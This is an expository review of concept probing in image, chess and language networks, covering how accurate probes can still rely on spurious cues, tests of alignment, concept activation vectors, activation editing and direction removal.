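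High accuracy rules out some explanations of what a probe detects. If a road appears in 80 per cent of the car images and 20 per cent of the others, a probe that detects only roads scores 80 per cent and fails the cut-off. But a probe can combine several such cues. If three cues each match the label on 80 per cent of images and err independently, a probe that follows the majority is right on 89.6 per cent of images. With five cues, it is right on 94 per cent. A "car" probe could therefore pass by detecting road, sky, buildings, lamp posts and pavement, without detecting a car. Real cues overlap, so the probe would probably need more of them.

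A probe can be accurate without detecting the named concept if other features also separate the test images that show the concept from those that don't. The train images have fewer such features than photographs, so an accuracy of 94 to 99 per cent on them is stronger evidence that the probes detect the named concepts than the same score on photographs would be. How well an accuracy cut-off ensures that a probe detects its concept therefore depends on which other features separate the two groups of test images.

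### Measuring alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measure to report alongside accuracy. These measures are possible because the photographs come with outlines of every labelled object.

Hard accuracy is a probe's accuracy on test images whose backgrounds have each been replaced with a random image that doesn't contain the concept. A probe that relies on pastures to detect horses should fail this test. Replacing the backgrounds lowered the accuracy of ordinary probes from 82.9 to 55.1 per cent, 5 points above chance.

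This test is the study's best evidence that probes rely on the background, because the ordinary probe plays no part in choosing the images. But the test is severe, because some objects fill as little as 1 per cent of the picture, so almost everything in it changes. A cut-out horse in a kitchen also looks unnatural, and the network may fail to recognise it. Measuring how far the network's accuracy falls on the same images would help to distinguish a misaligned probe from a network that fails to recognise the object.

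The segmentation score measures how much of the evidence for the concept comes from the object's location. A linear probe adds up weighted activations, so one can split its total by position. If $z_{c,h,w}$ is the activation of channel $c$ at height $h$ and width $w$, $v_{c,h,w}$ its weight, $b$ the bias, and the layer has $H \times W$ positions, then each position contributes

$$\phi_{h,w} = \frac{b}{HW} + \sum_c v_{c,h,w}\, z_{c,h,w}.$$

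These contributions add up to the probe's output before the sigmoid. The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions that falls within the object's outline. If a layer has four positions with contributions of 2.75, 0.75, −1.25 and 1.75, and the object occupies only the first, the score is $2.75 / (2.75 + 0.75 + 1.75) \approx 0.52$.

Ordinary probes scored 0.16 on average. A probe that spread its evidence evenly over the picture would score the share of the picture that the object fills, so this average is hard to interpret without knowing the average object size. An activation at one position in a late layer also depends on a large part of the image, so evidence inside the object's outline may partly come from its surroundings.

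The same contributions can be drawn over the image to form a concept localisation map. This takes one run of the network, whereas the occlusion test takes one for every position of the square. The maps showed that ordinary probes for cars often responded to wheels and the road beneath them. The probe for buildings often responded to an upper corner of the picture, possibly because sky there would indicate an outdoor scene. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found this cue hard to spot with other visualisation methods.

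The third measure, robustness to augmentation, tests whether the probe's result stays the same when the image changes in a way that should not matter. The changes were a mirror image, a greyscale version, added noise and a new background. If $\Delta z_i$ is the resulting change in the activations for image $i$ and the probe's direction $v$ has length 1, then the score over $N$ images is

$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|v \cdot \Delta z_i|}{\lVert \Delta z_i \rVert}.$$

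A score of 1 means that the change did not affect the probe. But a probe that detects nothing also scores high. A direction chosen at random would score about 0.997 in a space of 100,352 dimensions, the number of activations in the last block of ResNet-50. Robustness is therefore a merit only if the probe also detects the concept.

### Which probe designs did best

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared the ordinary probe with several alternatives. One uses the difference between the average activations of the two groups as its direction. An outline-trained probe learns to predict at which positions the object appears, and a mixed probe averages its direction with the ordinary one. Each design also has a pooled version, which gives a channel the same weight at every position. These are the averages over five runs, with 50 training images in each group:

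| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Outline-trained | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Mixed | 83.1% | 57.1% | 0.193 | 0.957 |
| Ordinary, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Difference of averages, pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.155 | 0.913 |
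| Outline-trained, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.993 |
| Mixed, pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 | 0.968 |

The outline-trained probes have the lowest accuracy but the highest hard accuracy and segmentation scores, so someone who chose a design by accuracy would reject the best-aligned one. Part of their advantage on the segmentation score comes from training on the same kind of outline that the score uses. They also tend to respond more to textures, such as shiny metal for cars, than to the features that best distinguish the object.

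The finding about pooling is more useful in practice, because pooling raised both accuracy and hard accuracy for every design and needs no outlines. It made the probe for buildings much less likely to rely on the corner of the picture. But pooling discards location, so it does not suit every concept. No design came close to full alignment, and the best hard accuracy was only 60.7 per cent.

More training images helped some probe designs more than others. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues varied the number of images in each group from 10 to 250, using concepts with at least 350 examples. As the number increased, ordinary and outline-trained probes became steadily more accurate, both on normal images and on those with new backgrounds. The difference-of-averages probe did well with few images but hardly improved with more, and its robustness declined.

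They attribute this to how each design treats exceptions. If 99 of 100 horse images show grass, the one horse on a beach barely changes the average. An ordinary probe adjusts its boundary to classify that image correctly, which can make it rely less on grass. By this reasoning, adding 50 images of horses in unusual places should improve alignment more than adding 50 of horses in pastures.

### Why a linear probe prefers the background

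A probe that reads thousands of activations can separate its training images in many ways, and the training method determines which one it finds. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that the usual methods favour features that vary a lot across images. When a flat boundary can separate the training images perfectly, logistic regression trained by gradient descent converges towards the boundary with the widest margin, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that still gives every training image a score at least 1 unit on the correct side of zero.

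Suppose one direction in activation space reflects the background and varies by about 5 units from image to image, while another reflects the bird and varies by about 1. To move an image 1 unit to the correct side, the background needs a weight of only 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the sum of squares. The bird needs a weight of 1, which adds 1. The background is therefore 25 times cheaper to use. In general, if $v_k$ is the probe's weight on direction $k$ after rescaling that direction to a variance of 1, and $\lambda_k$ is the original variance, the training minimises

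$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

The probe can use noise in the other directions to fit the few training images with misleading backgrounds. It can therefore reach perfect training accuracy while still relying heavily on the background.

Whitening removes this preference by transforming the activations so that every direction has the same variance and none are correlated. Holstege and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the kind of bird is correlated with the background. They measured accuracy for each combination of bird and background and reported the lowest. Whitening raised this figure by 13.5 percentage points compared with untreated activations, and by 23.6 points compared with scaling each activation to equal variance. Such scaling is common, but here it lowered the figure by about 10 points compared with untreated activations.

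Whitening needs no knowledge of the spurious feature and no extra labels, so it is an easy precaution. It helps only if the spurious feature varies more than the real one. On a text task where negation words were the spurious feature, whitening made no significant difference. For a concept such as "outdoor scene", which varies strongly across images, whitening could even remove the probe's useful preference for high-variance features.

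### The best detector and the best direction

A probe can also give weight to activations that have nothing to do with the concept. Suppose the concept adds 1 to activation $a_1$, and an unrelated change in lighting adds the same random amount to both $a_1$ and $a_2$. The difference $a_1 - a_2$ cancels the lighting and detects the concept perfectly, so an ideal linear probe has weights $(1, -1)$. The concept changes only $a_1$, so its direction is $(1, 0)$, at 45 degrees to the probe's. The probe detects the right concept, but its weights give a misleading description of how the network represents it.

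Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, recommend using the difference between the two group averages instead. In the example, this gives $(1, 0)$, because the lighting averages out. They tested this on real images with artificial concepts added, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and on drawn birds with exchangeable parts. They found the true direction by comparing the activations for the same image with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction than the weights of a linear classifier were, although the classifier separated the two groups better.

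These results seem to conflict with those of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, where the difference of averages had the lowest hard accuracy, but the two studies examine different disturbances. Averaging removes variation unrelated to the concept, such as lighting, but keeps whatever usually appears with the concept, such as the grass in most images of horses. Pahde and colleagues themselves suggest using an ordinary classifier to determine whether a concept is present.

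Related concepts cause the same difficulty. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, beards and neckties often appear together, and their concept activation vectors point in similar directions. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, add a penalty during training that pushes the directions of different concepts towards right angles. In tests on CelebA and on drawn birds, where 70 per cent of the birds with a given beak had a matching tail, the directions became almost perpendicular and still separated images with and without each concept about as well as before.

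The method imposes right angles between concept vectors, which is an assumption about how the network should represent concepts. If a network represents beards and moustaches in overlapping ways, the penalty distorts the result. The experiment also shows that separability does little to determine a vector's direction, since the researchers could turn the vectors considerably and still separate the examples almost as well.

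### The choice of example images

The example images that define a concept affect the direction even more. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes for 32 concepts on two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, using the same ResNet-18 scene classifier. They measured each probe's area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. The AUC averaged 92.0 per cent with ADE20k and 88.1 per cent with Pascal, but the average cosine similarity between the two directions for a concept was below 0.1.

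For "ceiling", the AUC was 96.6 per cent with one image collection and 93.0 per cent with the other, but the similarity between the two probes was only 0.27. The high AUCs therefore did not show that the probes had found the same thing. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the mismatch comes from differences between the collections. For example, dogs appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal images but only 0.5 per cent of the ADE20k images.

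Part of the disagreement may be noise, and comparing probes trained on two halves of the same collection would show how much. But the choice of collection also affected explanations that don't use probe directions. When Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 individual neurons with each collection, 60 received very different labels. For example, one neuron was labelled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

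They also predicted the network's answers directly from the human concept labels. The most important concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. If a collection has no label for ice rinks, the method can only use the labels that are there.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend example images that resemble the network's training data. Such images are suitable for studying how the network responds to its usual inputs, but they are less suitable for testing alignment because they probably contain the same spurious correlations. If the network and its probe were both trained on images where horses appear only in pastures, more such images will not show whether either detects horses. A good test also needs images that differ from the training data.

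### Several concepts that fit the same examples

Even if every label is correct, a probe may have learned a concept other than the named one. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, explains this with the philosophical distinction between a concept's extension, the set of things it applies to, and its meaning. Labelled images provide only part of the extension, and many meanings fit any such part. Räz suggests that a network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see an aeroplane. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised the same problem for language, where pointing at something does not settle which of its aspects a word refers to.

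In the train images, a passenger car is a wagon that contains a circle. If circles are the only cargo without corners, then "contains a circle" and "contains a shape without corners" apply to exactly the same wagons. A probe would get the same score for either concept on any test set drawn from these images, so even 100 per cent accuracy would not show which one it detects. Distinguishing them would require an image with an oval in a wagon.

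Räz also applies the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's argument that choosing the best explanation from a list gives a poor result if the list doesn't contain the true one. A method that picks the best-matching label for a neuron from a fixed vocabulary has this weakness, and the "horse" neuron above may be an example. Probing avoids part of the problem, because the user can define any concept by collecting images of it. But users normally test only the concept they have in mind and don't train probes for competing concepts.

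Räz proposes combining several methods as a partial remedy, reasoning that independent methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. Agreement between a probe and a localisation map adds little if both come from the same photographs of cars on roads, because they are then not independent. Probing can still be useful, because two concepts that apply to the same images lead to the same predictions about those images. The difference matters only for images where one concept applies and the other doesn't. Researchers can exclude the rival meanings that would matter in use, even though they can't exclude every one.

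### Choosing better test images

The simplest way to rule out a rival concept is to include hard negatives in the test set, which are images that show the rival without the named concept. Suppose 90 per cent of horse images show a pasture. If 10 per cent of the images without horses also do, a probe that detects only pastures scores 90 per cent on a balanced test set. Its score falls to 70 per cent if half of the images without horses show a pasture, and to 50 per cent, or chance level, if 90 per cent of them do. A probe that detects horses would do about equally well on all three test sets. Adding hard negatives can therefore make a 90 per cent cut-off much more informative without changing α.

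Images of horses away from pasture test whether a probe misses horses without their usual background, but an overall average can hide these errors. If half the test images show horses and a tenth of those show no pasture, a probe that misses every horse without pasture can still reach 95 per cent. It is better to report accuracy separately for images with both horse and pasture, only one of them, or neither, and apply the cut-off to the lowest score. This requires enough images of the rare combinations, since a score of 90 per cent on 50 images has a margin of error of about 8 points.

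Editing the concept out of a picture gives an even closer comparison, because everything else stays the same. *From Activation to Specificity* (2026) uses this approach to test regions of the human brain that respond strongly to pictures of a particular concept. It also uses images of other things that often appear with the concept. More than 70 per cent of the apparent concept detectors did not respond specifically to the concept. The percentage can't be applied to artificial networks, but the same test would work for probes.

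Hard negatives are also useful for training. With the correct labels, the 50 false positives that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues labelled "present" would show an ordinary probe what to ignore. Their paper suggests this as future work, along with training on altered images. A test of alignment has to use a change that the probe has not seen in training, so researchers who train a probe on images with random backgrounds can't also use random backgrounds to test it.

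Synthetic images give the most control because a program can vary one property and keep all others fixed. Räz recommends them for testing methods of concept detection, and Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, call for three-dimensional scenes with automatic labels. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) introduces Elements, a synthetic dataset from which researchers can build custom sets of example images. Some concepts are hard to separate even in synthetic images. Lee and colleagues give the example of cars, which usually have wheels, and wheels are round. Removing the wheels to test a probe for cars also changes the car.

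The drawn trains would allow a more precise test than the grey square. The program could draw each train twice, once with a circle in a wagon and once with a hexagon, leaving every other line unchanged. The output of a probe for passenger cars should change for nearly every pair in which that wagon held the only circle. Counting these changes would replace the judgement by eye with a number and show whether the probe responds to the circle or just to the wagon around it.

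## Whether the network uses the concept the probe finds

A probe might detect yellow bellies perfectly, with no help from the background, in a bird network that never uses them to name a species. It helps to separate three claims about a concept:

- The concept is decodable if a classifier can predict it from the activations.
- The network represents the concept if training has produced activations that stand for the concept itself, and not just for something that accompanies it or for parts that the probe puts together.
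- The network uses the concept if its output would change when the information about the concept in its activations changed.

Held-out accuracy measures only whether a probe can decode a concept. Baselines and alignment tests help to show whether the network represents the concept, but showing that the network uses it requires changing something inside the network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that many probes can be equally accurate while relying on different directions, so accuracy doesn't show which direction, if any, the network uses.

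Suppose activations $a_1$ and $a_2$ both match the concept on 95 per cent of images, but the next layer gives $a_2$ a weight of zero. A probe on either activation scores 95 per cent, even though changing $a_2$ cannot affect the output. A probe's accuracy therefore does not show whether the network uses the activation, and the probes on the fifty traffic-signal networks had the same limitation.

### Sensitivity along a concept's direction

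Kim and colleagues test for use by measuring how the output responds to a small push along the concept activation vector. Let $a$ be the activations of one layer for an image $x$, let $h_k(a)$ be the score that the rest of the network computes for class $k$, and let $v$ be the vector for concept $C$, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity is the directional derivative

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(a + \epsilon v) - h_k(a)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(a) \cdot v.$$

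The gradient $\nabla h_k(a)$ gives how fast the class score rises with each activation. The probe from the first worked example has weights $(2, -1)$, so $v \approx (0.89, -0.45)$. If the class score rises by 3 per unit of $a_1$ and by 1 per unit of $a_2$, the sensitivity is $3 \times 0.89 - 1 \times 0.45 \approx 2.2$. If the slopes are 1 and 2 instead, the sensitivity is zero, although the probe's accuracy is unchanged.

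The method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), summarises these values for a whole class as

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of images of class } k \text{ with } S_{C,k}(x) > 0}{\text{number of images of class } k}.$$

A score of 1 for "striped" and "zebra" means a small push towards "striped" raises the zebra score for every zebra image. Only the sign of the sensitivity counts, so a concept with a tiny but consistent effect also scores 1.

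Any set of images yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They keep the same concept images and retrain the vector against new random images, typically 500 times. They accept the concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In one image network, this test removed misleadingly high scores for "dotted" on zebras.

The test is weaker than it seems, because the concept images stay the same in every run. Suppose they are another random set, the vector is the difference between the two group averages, and the class score is a weighted sum of the activations. Each run then gives a score of 1 if the fixed set has a higher average class score than the new batch, and 0 if it has a lower one. A fixed set slightly above average therefore scores 1 in most runs, and over 500 runs, doing so in 55 per cent of them is already statistically significant. In this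 simple case, about nine in ten random sets would pass.

A better comparison is with directions unrelated to the concept. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) does this with a test from RCAV, a method that Pfau and colleagues published in 2020. The test moves the activations along the concept's direction, measures the change in the probability of the class, and compares this with the change for random directions. In a layer with thousands of activations, a direction drawn uniformly from the whole space may hardly affect the output, so vectors trained on random sets of images would be a stricter comparison.

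Kim and colleagues also checked TCAV scores against a case with a roughly known answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. To find out what each network relied on, they tested it on pictures without captions. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption. For cucumbers, this varied between networks. The TCAV scores closely matched both results. This is good evidence that the method can distinguish two strong cues, but a test on four networks can't show how often it goes wrong with weaker ones.

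### The direction that detects and the direction that encodes

The sensitivity test assumes that moving along the probe's weights is the same as adding the concept. It often isn't, as the earlier example with lighting showed. Doumanoglou and colleagues describe the problem with a model in which the activations at one position of the image are

$$x = \alpha s + \beta d.$$

Here $s$ is the encoding direction, along which the network represents the concept, and $\alpha$ is how strongly the concept is present. The distractor $d$ is a direction for something unrelated, and its amount $\beta$ varies independently of the concept. A probe needs a decoding direction $w$ with $w \cdot s = 1$ and $w \cdot d = 0$, so that $w \cdot x = \alpha$. The best decoding direction therefore depends on both the concept and the distractor.

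In the lighting example, $s = (1, 0)$, $d = (1, 1)$ and $w = (1, -1)$. A sensitivity test along $w$ can then be wrong in both directions:

- If the output is $a_1 + a_2$, adding the concept raises it by 1, but the slope along $w$ is zero. The test misses a real dependence.
- If the output is $a_2$ alone, adding the concept changes nothing, but the slope along $w$ is −1. The test reports a dependence that doesn't exist.

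The encoding direction can be estimated from the probe's own output $z = w \cdot x$:

$$\hat s = \frac{\operatorname{cov}[x, z]}{\operatorname{var}[z]}.$$

In the example, $z = \alpha$. The first activation, $\alpha + \beta$, varies with $z$ and the second, $\beta$, doesn't, so the formula correctly gives $(1, 0)$. The formula relies on the distractor being independent of the concept, so it would fail for horses that usually stand in pastures.

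Pahde and colleagues tested how the choice of direction affects TCAV scores, using drawn birds whose class depends on a single part, such as the beak or the wings. A network has to use that part, so its score should be far from 0.5. The scores were as far from 0.5 as possible on all three networks tested when the direction was the difference of averages, which estimates the encoding direction. They were closer to 0.5 on two of the three networks when the direction came from the weights of linear classifiers.

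Pahde and colleagues also retrained networks to ignore a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, by penalising sensitivity along the timestamp's direction. Before the correction, a method that traces the output back to the pixels attributed 62 per cent of the evidence behind the VGG16 network's output to the timestamp. Using classifier weights as the direction lowered this share only to between 54 and 60 per cent, while using the difference of averages lowered it to 26 per cent. On the other two networks, none of the directions made much difference.

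### Editing activations

Instead of measuring a slope, one can make the network process an image as if a concept were present and see what it outputs. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2023) proposed a way to do this in *On Modifying a Neural Network's Perception* and tested it further in a 2025 workshop paper, *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network*. They worked mainly with train network A, which recognises war trains and empty trains:

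1. Take 200 images with the concept and 200 without it.
2. For each neuron, measure how well its activation separates the two groups. The measure that worked best is 1 minus the overlap between the two distributions of activations.
3. Select the neurons above a cut-off, and record each one's median activation for images with the concept and for images without it.
4. To insert the concept into a new image, set the selected neurons to their "present" medians. To remove it, use the "absent" medians.

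They choose the cut-off separately for each concept by lowering it until adding 15 more neurons brings no improvement on validation images. The ontology gives the correct result of each edit. For example, a train with a passenger car but no reinforced wagon should become type A when a reinforced wagon is inserted. These are the shares of images on which network A's output did what the ontology predicts:

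| Concept | Neurons edited | Inserted, output should stay | Inserted, output should change | Removed, output should stay | Removed, output should change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty train | 14 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Has a passenger car | 21 | 98.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% | 91.0% |
| Has a reinforced wagon | 18 | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 92.0% |
| War train | 11 | 100.0% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

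The results for reinforced wagons are the most convincing, because a reinforced wagon makes a train type A only if the train also has a passenger car. Neurons that only signal "type A" would give the wrong answer for trains without a passenger car. The same neurons would do well on the empty train and war train concepts, since inserting either one should always produce type A.

The way the neurons are chosen weakens the evidence. The procedure sets the cut-off by whether the edits produce the expected outputs, so it selects for neurons with the desired effect. Testing on new images rules out memorisation, but the experiment doesn't show that every neuron that detects a concept also influences the output.

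High accuracy and influence did coincide on the trains. In the 2023 version, the researchers counted single neurons from which a linear classifier could detect a concept with more than 95 per cent accuracy. They found 15 to 22 for each of the four concepts in the table, and none for four non-relevant concepts, including open roofs.

The 2025 paper also tested editing with a probe, by computing activations that make the probe give the desired answer. The output then matched the ontology on 89 to 92 per cent of images, compared with 92 to 98 per cent for the medians. One likely reason is that a probe can decode a concept using activations that don't encode it. In the lighting example, lowering $a_2$ flips the probe's answer just as well as raising $a_1$ does, but only $a_1$ encodes the concept.

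Edits can also show whether the network connects two concepts. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained probes for "empty train" and "has a passenger car", each about 99 per cent accurate. When they inserted "empty train" into 1,000 images of trains with passenger cars, the passenger-car probe switched to "absent" in 95.6 per cent of them. When they inserted a passenger car into 1,000 images of empty trains, the empty-train probe did so in only 2 per cent.

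They conclude that the network has not learned that a train with a passenger car isn't empty. Another possibility is that it recognises empty trains directly, from the lack of shapes, without using its passenger-car neurons. Either way, a justification that uses this axiom would be true of the train but wouldn't describe a step the network takes, even though both probes are nearly perfect.

The results on real photographs are more mixed. In a network that sorts traffic signs into four classes, inserting or removing a black symbol or a black band had the expected effect in 91 to 99.9 per cent of cases, counting successes as in the table for the trains. When inserting a band should have changed nothing, it changed nothing in every case. The ImageNet test used a network called MobileNetV2 and one dog breed, the Rhodesian ridgeback. Covering the dogs' faces lowered accuracy on this breed from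 70 to 36 per cent, and inserting the concept "Rhodesian ridgeback face" into 109 neurons raised it back to 64 per cent.

The recovery is weaker evidence than the drop. The concept "Rhodesian ridgeback face" is nearly the same as the class "Rhodesian ridgeback", so pushing 109 neurons towards their usual values for that face might make the network output "Rhodesian ridgeback" for almost any picture. Making the same change while the network processes pictures of other dogs would test this.

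### Removing a direction

If a network uses a concept, deleting the information about it should make the network worse at its task. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) describes the usual way to do this, which is to project the activations onto the plane at right angles to the concept activation vector:

$$a' = a - (v \cdot a)\,v.$$

With the weights $(2, -1)$, the activations $(1.5, 0.5)$ become $(0.5, 1)$. The weighted sum is now $2 \times 0.5 - 1 = 0$, as it is for every other image, so the probe can no longer tell the images apart. The edited activations then go through the rest of the network. Elazar and colleagues introduced this test for language models in 2021 and called it amnesic probing. They found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much performance on the task drops, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) recount in *Decodability is Not Causality*.

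Removing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe may find the concept along another. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeatedly trained a probe and removed its direction. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) point out that later layers can partly recover the concept, because this method removes only what a linear probe can detect. They add that the method can also destroy other useful information, because probes rely on features besides the concept. If a probe for cars responds partly to roads, as the experiment with false positives suggested, removing its direction also removes some information about roads.

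Neither a drop in performance after removing the probe's directions nor the lack of one proves whether the network used the concept. Removing the same number of random directions shows how large a drop to expect from the procedure itself.

Recent work on language models shows that a probe can be accurate without closely matching the features that influence the model's answer. Tiwari and colleagues studied a probe for whether a statement is true, in a model that had to answer "True" or "False". They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many separate features, and ranked the features by their alignment with the probe and by their influence on the answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

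Removing features that ranked high in both lists changed 13 to 27 per cent of the answers, compared with 6 per cent for features that mattered only to the probe and 1 per cent for random ones. Ranking the features on one half of the statements and testing on the other narrowed the gap between the first two groups to 12.2 against 8.5 per cent. So some of the features that seemed to matter only to the probe probably influence the answer too.

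*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) is one of the few studies that relate a direction's influence on the model to a cut-off for probe scores. It removed a probe's direction from each of three language models, using a cut-off of 0.70. Removing the directions that scored 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, while removing the one that scored 0.778 reduced the target behaviour by 4.8 percentage points. The direction that scored 0.632 was significantly better than chance, so statistical significance was too weak a test of whether a direction influenced behaviour. Three directions from three different models can't establish what the cut-off should be.

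Even nearly perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee that the network uses the concept a probe finds. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that process both text and images. Probes on the layers of interest were at least 99.9 per cent accurate in both. Intervening on a single direction worked in one model, but in the other, intervening on one or several directions had no effect specific to spatial tasks.

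### Chess networks

In chess, researchers can measure how much a concept matters by having networks play each other. The best-known early study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, did not do this. The researchers trained linear probes on a network that had learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. They probed 20 successive blocks with 16,384 activations each, using up to 100,000 positions per concept. Some concepts, such as material and king safety, came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. The researchers defined another 116 for more specific features, such as pawn arrangement. For comparison, they also trained probes on the network's input and on random numbers.

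Many concepts were easier to read from the activations than from the input. From the tenth block on, a linear probe explained more than 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Probes for threats were most accurate at an early block and much less accurate later. The researchers suggest that the network uses threats for intermediate calculations, then discards them or stores them in a form that linear probes can't read.

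They state that probing measures correlation, not causation, and explain why intervening is hard in chess. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Editing the activations avoids this problem, but may put the network into a state that no real position would produce.

Pálsson and Björnsson measured importance by retraining the network. They used Stockfish 15.1, which evaluates positions with a small neural network. They trained one regular version and six restricted ones, each without any training positions that contain a certain concept. "Bishop pair", for example, means that only one player has a pair of bishops. Each restricted version then played 9,000 games against the regular one. They converted the results into Elo points, the usual measure of playing strength:

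| Concept missing from training | Share of points won | Loss in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Queen advantage | 45.5% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Bishop pair | 46.9% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Rook pair | 48.3% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Knight pair | 48.6% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Bishops of opposite colours | 49.0% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five pawns on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The researchers had made up the last concept expecting it to be irrelevant, and its effect was indeed not significant. They then trained three types of probe on the second layer, using a million positions: ridge regression, which is linear, a set of decision trees, and a neural network with two hidden layers. The table shows how strongly different measures correlated with the loss in Elo points:

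| Measure | Linear | Decision trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the regular network | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy lead over an untrained network | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy lead over the restricted network | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that accuracy alone is an unreliable guide to importance. For example, bishop pairs and knight pairs had almost the same probe accuracy, but bishop pairs were worth about twice as many Elo points. The researchers also predicted each concept's Elo loss from the linear probe's accuracy, using a fit to the other five concepts, and their average error was 9.6 points. Guessing the average loss of the other five would have given an average error of 10.2 points, so knowing the accuracy hardly helped.

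With only six concepts, the correlations are very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the correlation of 0.69 runs from about −0.3 to 0.96, so the data don't establish that accuracy and importance are related, or that neural-network probes are a better guide than linear ones. The lead over the restricted network looks more promising, with an average prediction error of 3.7 points for the neural-network probe. But calculating the lead requires retraining the network without the concept, and anyone who has done that can measure the concept's importance directly by playing games.

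Retraining also measures something slightly different from editing. It shows how much worse the network plays if it never sees certain positions, and another network might compensate by learning something else. The version trained without queen advantages still valued queens, but at about half a pawn less. Pálsson and Björnsson add that leaving out positions may remove other useful concepts that tend to occur in them.

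In a separate experiment, they showed that a linear probe can miss information that the output depends on. They trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and reconstruct the position from them. As training went on, the reconstructions stayed accurate or improved, but a linear probe on the 32 numbers became worse at detecting whether White had a queen. The numbers had to contain that information, since the network reconstructed the position from them alone, and a neural-network probe could still detect it.

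### When detection is enough

Some uses of probes don't require the network to use the concept. For example, someone using a bird network to search an archive for photographs of birds with visible yellow bellies needs only a probe that finds them reliably, even if its weights don't point along the encoding direction.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues describe probes as a way to turn activations into statements about a network's internal state. Claiming that the activations distinguish long trains from short ones doesn't require evidence that this distinction influences the network's output, but such evidence is needed to claim that the network chose type B because the train is long.

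Whether monitoring requires the network to use the concept depends on the aim. A reliable detector is enough to raise an alarm whenever a concept appears in the input, as long as the images stay similar to those used to test it. If the aim is to predict what the network will do, the concept also has to predict the output. A concept that the network doesn't use can do this as long as it occurs together with one that the network does use, but the alarm fails when the two no longer occur together. Further training can also break a detector, because nothing in the training preserves information that the network doesn't need.
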